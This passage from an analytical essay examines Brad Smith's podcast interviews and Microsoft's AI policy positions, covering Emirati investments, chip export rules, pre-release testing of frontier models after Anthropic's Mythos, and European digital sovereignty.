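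Smith argues that rural places have the most to gain from AI, and gives medicine as an example. He says that 198 rural counties have no doctor, and praises software, including Microsoft's own, that takes notes so that doctors can see more patients. This software would help in the many counties with a few overworked doctors, but not in those with none.

### DeepSeek and a second meaning of diffusion

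The January episode also covers DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot is free and whose models anyone may download and adapt. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, where the Chinese technology company Huawei helps promote DeepSeek, its use is two to four times as high as in other regions. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from China and Russia, so the figures for those countries are among the least certain.

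Smith says the lesson for American policymakers is that "the real competition is also about diffusion", and that Chinese AI is accelerating in Africa while American AI is not. He now uses "diffusion" to mean suppliers' market share, whereas Ding uses it to mean how widely a country uses a technology. Ding told Smith that a country shouldn't worry much about who supplies the technology. On that view, a Kenyan business gains as much from a good Chinese model as from an equally good American one.

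Microsoft's report mentions two other reasons to care about market share, Chinese influence and the limited oversight of models that anyone can copy. These are arguments about security and power, and they need their own evidence. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to care.

### Three Emirati guests and Microsoft's money in Abu Dhabi

Microsoft has invested heavily in the United Arab Emirates, which leads its ranking. In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that Smith would join G42's board. G42 promised to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The Associated Press noted in *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* (2024) that the country's national security adviser oversees G42. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cited reports that G42 had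 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and scale back its presence in China.

In November 2025, Microsoft put its total spending in the Emirates at $15.2 billion for 2023 to 2029. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025, including its stake in G42 and more than $4.6 billion on data centres. It planned to spend at least another $5.5 billion on data centres by 2029. The company cited the Emirates' first place in its own AI Diffusion Report as evidence that customers would want this capacity.

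Smith has interviewed three Emiratis: the AI minister in *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama*, the head of the state oil company in *Dr. Sultan Al Jaber*, and the head of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala in *His Excellency Khaldoon Al Mubarak* (2026).

| Episode | Microsoft's position in the Emirates | What listeners hear about business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Al Olama, October 2023 | G42 is a partner for its cloud services | Microsoft is a "keen partner" in the government's AI camps |
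| Al Jaber, June 2024 | It has announced the G42 stake and Smith's board seat | The guest is attending Microsoft's CEO Summit and looks forward to "our partnership" |
| Al Mubarak, February 2026 | It plans to spend $15.2 billion by 2029 | The two men have a "professional relationship" and a "partnership" |

Nobody mentions G42 in any of the three episodes. Microsoft's stake didn't exist when Al Olama appeared, but by June 2024 Smith could have disclosed it in one sentence. He and Lavista Ferres also leave it out of both special editions, where they present the Emirates as a model for other countries. Listeners should know that Microsoft has billions of dollars at stake in the Emirates' success.

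Al Olama partly blames the Middle East's decline on a ban on the printing press, which he dates to 1515 and says lasted more than 180 years. Calligraphers were afraid of losing their jobs, and religious scholars feared the press would spread corrupting ideas. He wants officials to understand AI before they restrict it, so his first training programme was for them, and more than 400 had graduated. He also worries that AI could help bad actors make a dangerous disease.

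Al Jaber talks mostly about energy, which Microsoft's data centres need in large amounts. He says the electricity used by data centres worldwide will double from 400 terawatt-hours by 2030, but also that it will rise by 700. These figures conflict, because doubling would add only 400. He presided over the COP28 climate conference in Dubai while running an oil company, and Smith mentions the criticism of this when he asks what the journey was like for him. Al Jaber answers that the "perceived conflict of interest turned out to be an asset".

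No one raises surveillance as a concern, though two of the guests say things that could have led to it. Al Olama wanted to know whether Emirati citizens were using AI, so he asked the telephone companies to check their data traffic. The companies could tell which customers were Emirati because people must identify themselves to get a line. He may have seen only totals, but a government that can find out which nationality uses ChatGPT might be able to find out much more. Smith doesn't raise this, and next asks about the biggest challenge Al Olama has had to overcome.

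Al Mubarak describes a government app with more than 1,100 services, including traffic fines, health records, children's schooling and business licences. It can direct an injured person to the hospital with the shortest queue. Smith admires how residents report potholes through the app and hear back, and he connects this with trust. He doesn't ask who can see the data or what happens to residents who use the app to make more sensitive complaints, and human rights don't come up in any of the three conversations.

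Smith could have explained what Microsoft's binding agreement with G42 forbids, which would have been more useful to listeners than another compliment. The agreement, written in consultation with the US and UAE governments, covers data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

### Who may supply and buy the technology

By early 2024, before Smith interviewed Ding, competition regulators in Washington, London and Brussels were looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. That February, Microsoft published its AI Access Principles. It promised to give developers broad access to AI models and tools on its cloud, not to use their confidential data to compete with them, and to let customers move their data to another provider. The principles addressed real worries about Microsoft's power, but they were only the company's own promises. Smith's talk *The New AI Economy* came out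 on the podcast in March.

A year later, the dispute was about which countries could buy American chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips. GZERO Media explained that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits, India, Switzerland, Israel and many others could buy a limited number of advanced chips, and China and Russia could buy none.

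In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which Microsoft published about two weeks after the Ding episode, Smith wanted to drop the rule's caps and middle tier but keep its security standards for data centres. Microsoft had many data centres in middle-tier countries, including the Emirates. Customers there feared running short of computing power, he wrote, and would turn to China.

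Semafor (2025) noted that the rule was meant to limit China's access to the most advanced technology. A chip sold legally to a third country can be smuggled into China, or a Chinese company can rent time on it remotely. Security standards reduce both risks, but only if operators follow them and inspectors catch those who don't. A cap limits the damage when inspections fail. It also keeps more of the world's most powerful computers in countries that the US government trusts.

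Ding's thesis partly supports Smith. A middle-tier country lacks the secure supply that Smith considers essential, and an unreliable supplier is a good reason for a country to seek digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data and computing services it depends on. But the thesis is about growth over decades, while the security case is about what China could do with a very capable model within a few years. Preventing that might justify slower growth elsewhere. Smith's best argument is the practical one about China, which depends on whether Chinese firms could supply the chips that American firms were not allowed to sell.

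The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In September, it licensed Microsoft to send the Emirates Nvidia chips with the computing power of 60,400 older A100 chips. The equivalent of 21,500 A100s was already there. The Associated Press pointed out in *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) that Trump had said such chips would stay in the United States. The licences came with strict security conditions, much as Smith had wanted. Four months later in Davos, Al Mubarak told Smith that chips, data centres and energy were all still in short supply.

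## The June 2026 episode with Rishi Sunak: testing AI models before release

Three years after his licensing speech, Smith returned to the regulation of powerful models in an interview with Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from 2022 to 2024. They spoke in May 2026 during Microsoft's CEO Summit, and the episode, the podcast's longest interview, came out on 1 June. Much of the hour is about pre-release testing, in which a government body checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the developer deploys it.

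Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, prompted the discussion. Smith explains in Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment* that it is a general-purpose model that is extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. It can read a program's source code, or reconstruct the code from the finished program, and find bugs that nobody has fixed. A software company could use it to repair its products, but a ransomware gang could use it to break into them, so Anthropic restricted access to let defenders fix their systems first.

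Listeners learn in the introduction that Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, which is more than they learned about G42 in the Emirati episodes. His roles mean that nobody in the conversation was independent of the companies under discussion. Sunak jokes about this, saying "I would say this, wouldn't I?" before he praises Anthropic for talking to the White House about Mythos.

### Bletchley Park and after

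Sunak starts the story in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met him together in Downing Street. They told him their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders had to prepare for new risks. The next day, he told his staff he wanted a summit. Some officials doubted they could organise one in six months, but it took place that November at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War.

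For Sunak, the most important result was an agreement that governments would build up their own expertise and companies would let government experts test new models for cyber, biological, nuclear and other security risks before release. He didn't want companies "marking their own homework". His government passed no new law on AI, but it founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, where Britain's testers work. Sunak stresses that the institute is a technical body, not a regulator, and he thinks this is why companies trusted it with their models.

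Sunak also invited China, against the advice of some in Washington and elsewhere. He reasoned that China was the other superpower developing the technology and faced the same risks. China and the United States both signed the summit's general declaration. But Sunak limited some sessions to close allies, and the testing agreement did not include China, so it never covered companies such as DeepSeek.

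The common front broke down at the Paris summit in early 2025, where neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. Sunak blames people who used the security agenda to push social and economic causes, which turned a bipartisan subject into a partisan one. Smith agrees that a broader agenda makes it harder to hold a group together. This may be part of the explanation, but Smith has just recalled a different one, Vice President Vance's worry that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China. That objection applies to security rules too.

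### The European law

Sunak cites the European Union's AI Act as his example of regulation that goes too far. He describes it as a top-down law of several hundred pages on a technology whose future nobody knows. Smith puts its length at "a couple hundred pages"; the official English text has 144. Sunak adds that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on European competitiveness, has called for watering down or pausing the Act. Neither man gives an argument in favor of it.

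There are good reasons, especially when it comes to the most powerful models. Much of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the chapter on general-purpose models has only six of its 113 articles. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful of these models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and demand its withdrawal. Companies that sell in Europe can't opt out, and one law for 27 countries avoids the patchwork of national rules that Smith complains about later in the interview.

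One weakness of the Act, which Sunak could have pointed out, is that it leaves most testing to the developers, who may therefore assess their own models until the Commission steps in. Britain's institute was designed to solve that problem, but it can't order a company to do anything. A government can have both expert testers and a law behind them, and the complaint about the Act's length doesn't count against a short law that covers only the most powerful models.

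### Cyberattacks and goodwill

Smith says people who worried about AI used to raise engineered viruses and nuclear weapons first, but cyberattacks turned out to be the immediate problem. He thinks one reason is that far more people try to launch cyberattacks every day than try to create viruses. Smith discussed security on the podcast in January 2024 with Nate Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, but Mythos made the subject more urgent.

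Sunak worries most about attacks by states. An attack costs little, can do great damage and is hard to trace, so the government behind it can deny responsibility. AI makes such attacks easier to automate. He expects big banks to cope, but not necessarily small lenders and utilities, which aren't used to spending heavily on security.

Cyberattacks are therefore the nearest danger, but not necessarily the worst. A single engineered pandemic could kill more people than ransomware attacks, even if few people try to cause one. Restricted release also works better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because software companies can fix a flaw in weeks if they learn of it first, but no government can make its population immune to an unknown virus that quickly.

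Smith says the United States had decided not to require developers to submit their models to the government, on the theory that having no such requirement would speed up innovation. That left Anthropic without clear rules for releasing Mythos, which he calls perhaps the world's best model. Anthropic could have released it anyway, but held back because it was cautious and the White House persuaded it to wait. Smith says this approach "may work for the month of May" but won't scale, because it depends on people's good nature and on one government noticing a danger in time.

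Sunak agrees that governments can no longer improvise. At a minimum, he wants a threshold for deciding which models to test and an independent expert body, preferably linked to government, to test them. Someone also has to decide who gets early access to a model like Mythos. He speaks of "guidelines, guardrails" and a framework, but doesn't say whether he now wants a law, and Smith doesn't ask him.

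### A test of voluntary cooperation

Sunak says the Bletchley agreements "have stood the test of time". Mythos is good evidence for this, since Anthropic held it back without a law requiring it to and let the US government test it. But Sunak and Smith don't discuss what should happen if a government finds a danger and the developer disagrees.

The question came up later that month. The government asked Anthropic to take its model Fable off the market over a cybersecurity risk. Smith told Nolan that Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department then used export controls against the company, and its order removed both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Within weeks, officials also pressed OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and give early access only to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July, Fable was back on the market and GPT-5.6 was about to launch.

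Anthropic may have had good reasons to refuse, but voluntary cooperation offered no way to settle the dispute. Voluntary testing can reveal a danger without giving a government the power to make a reluctant company act on the result. Officials therefore used a law that wasn't written for AI models available over the internet. Legal experts doubted that the order would have survived a court challenge. The government hasn't published the standard it applied to either company or said which models it will vet in future.

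### One certificate for many countries

Smith doesn't want developers to repeat the same tests in every country. If the results differed, a company such as Barclays might have to use one model in Britain and another in the United States. He told Euronews in 2023 that AI regulation needed international coordination (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). He recommends to Sunak the system that governments created for commercial aviation towards the end of the Second World War. One country certifies a new aircraft, and the others accept its certificate. Smith calls this reciprocity, though the usual term is mutual recognition.

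Sunak had hoped for something similar from a network of security institutes. If the American institute said a model was fine, Britain would accept that finding, and the United States would do the same for models the British institute had approved.

This is a sensible goal, and Microsoft would save money if it could sell the same product everywhere after one round of tests. But aviation certificates matter because airlines can't legally fly passengers in an aircraft without one. Sunak's institute doesn't issue certificates, so foreign governments could recognise only its opinion. Smith's approach needs the kind of law that Sunak was proud not to have passed, and neither of them mentions this conflict.

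Countries also stop recognising certificates when they lose trust in the authority that issued them. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and European officials reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. AI may be even harder to certify, because a developer can update a model or connect it to new tools the day after a government tests it.

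### Digital sovereignty

Trust between governments is already weaker than it was in 2023. According to Sunak, all the frontier models (the most capable at a given time) come from the United States, as do many of the largest cloud companies. European leaders ask whether Washington might use this dependence against them. Sunak says they appreciate Microsoft's written promises, but Smith anticipates their objection, "Will your government?", because Microsoft has to obey the US government and can't guarantee how that government will behave.

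Sunak divides digital sovereignty into two problems. The first is control of data, or who can see a country's information. The second is continuity of service, or whether a country can keep using the systems it relies on every day. He mentions the "famed kill switch", which people fear someone abroad could use to turn these systems off. A European data centre may help protect data, but it doesn't guarantee continuity if an American company runs it.

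Sunak doesn't think Europe can realistically build a complete set of its own technologies. He argues that there is "no free lunch", because a more independent service may be slower, more expensive or less advanced. It may also be easier to attack, since a global cloud company sees more hostile activity and can learn from it. He therefore thinks governments should accept these drawbacks only where they need independence most. Elsewhere, they might use American models but protect their data and build their software so that they can switch models. He also advises medium-sized countries to become indispensable in some part of the supply chain, so that they can retaliate if anyone cuts them off.

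The advice to compare costs is sound, but Sunak's list of costs suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services to European governments and companies. He even says "we" when he talks about the company's cloud business. He leaves out the risks of relying on a few big providers, whose failures can affect many customers at once. How much a country should pay to avoid this reliance depends on how likely a cut-off is, and the June order against Anthropic made one look more likely.

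After the order, a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight, and a French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith told Nolan that Europeans had misread the order, because Washington wanted Fable off the market for everyone, including Americans. But a British hospital loses the service either way. Smith accepted that the United States and its technology companies have to prove they are reliable suppliers, since foreign customers won't buy without "continuity of supply". In February 2026 Microsoft had helped to create the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of companies from several countries that promise to respect privacy and the rule of law, though their promises don't bind the US government.

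### What Smith asked for in 2025 and 2026

Smith criticises America's lack of rules, but he had not always pressed for them himself. Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that May, asked for faster building permits, more electricians, training in AI skills, open government data and looser limits on chip exports. He didn't mention licences, safety brakes or pre-release testing there.

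Axios (2025) reported that the four executives at the hearing pressed for minimal regulation, which describes Altman better than Smith. Altman had asked Congress for licensing two years earlier, but Tech Policy Press reported that he now said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Altman said he didn't think so and Smith said yes.

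Microsoft's lobbying was harder to reconcile with its earlier plan. Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had joined Google, Meta and Amazon in backing a ban of at least ten years on state AI laws. Microsoft's chief scientist had warned that a lack of regulation would hold the country back. The company declined to comment.

Smith may have changed his mind, or he may have chosen subjects that a Republican committee would welcome. In February 2026 he was still telling a summit in India that AI companies don't need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). In 2020 he had called for laws because some developers wouldn't do the right thing.

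After Mythos, he asked for rules again, complaining to Nolan in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent or complete ones. He supported assessing frontier models before release, but said export controls were the only tool the government had. He wanted regulation that was light but still strong enough to work.

His requests became more specific in a BBC podcast interview released on 11 October. Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC*, lists three:

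- **An emergency brake** for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. As in his 2023 plan, the cloud underneath would need one too.
- **Mandatory incident reports.** If AI agents "break loose" and get into someone's systems, the company would have to tell the victims, as companies already do after data breaches.
- **A decision on government sign-off.** Smith called this the most important question: should government evaluators have to approve frontier models before release?

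He also said that voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough. He had made the comparison with milk before. In February 2024 he asked, in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), whether AI shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. Milk inspectors know what level of bacteria is too high, but governments would still have to agree on what makes a model too dangerous to sell.

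The argument about sovereignty also raises a concern about the emergency brake. A brake in Microsoft's cloud could stop a dangerous AI, but it would be under American control. European governments will want to know who can order the company to use it.

Smith wants Britain to lead on the new rules because he considers its institute the best in the world at testing models, and because the US government is less suspicious of Britain than of the EU. Microsoft has its own reasons to stay on good terms with Britain. Smith announced a $30 billion investment there in September 2025, and six months later he wrote on Microsoft's blog about working with the country's competition regulator on cloud services.

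| | 2023 | May 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government role before release | A new agency licenses powerful models | Not in the written testimony | Government tests models; sign-off is an open question | Returned, but softer |
| Safety brakes | Required for critical infrastructure | Not in the written testimony | Required for autonomous devices too | Returned, broader |
| Incident reports | Developers report problems to the agency | Not in the written testimony | Companies must also tell victims | Returned, broader |
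| International rules | Countries should coordinate | Other countries should adopt American-backed standards | Countries accept each other's tests | Stayed, in changing forms |

The softening in the first row matters most. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* (2026) reports that Smith called for independent government bodies to evaluate new AI. That request is clear, but a licensing agency with the power to suspend a licence could have taken Fable off the market when Anthropic refused, while evaluators who can only report what they find could not have.
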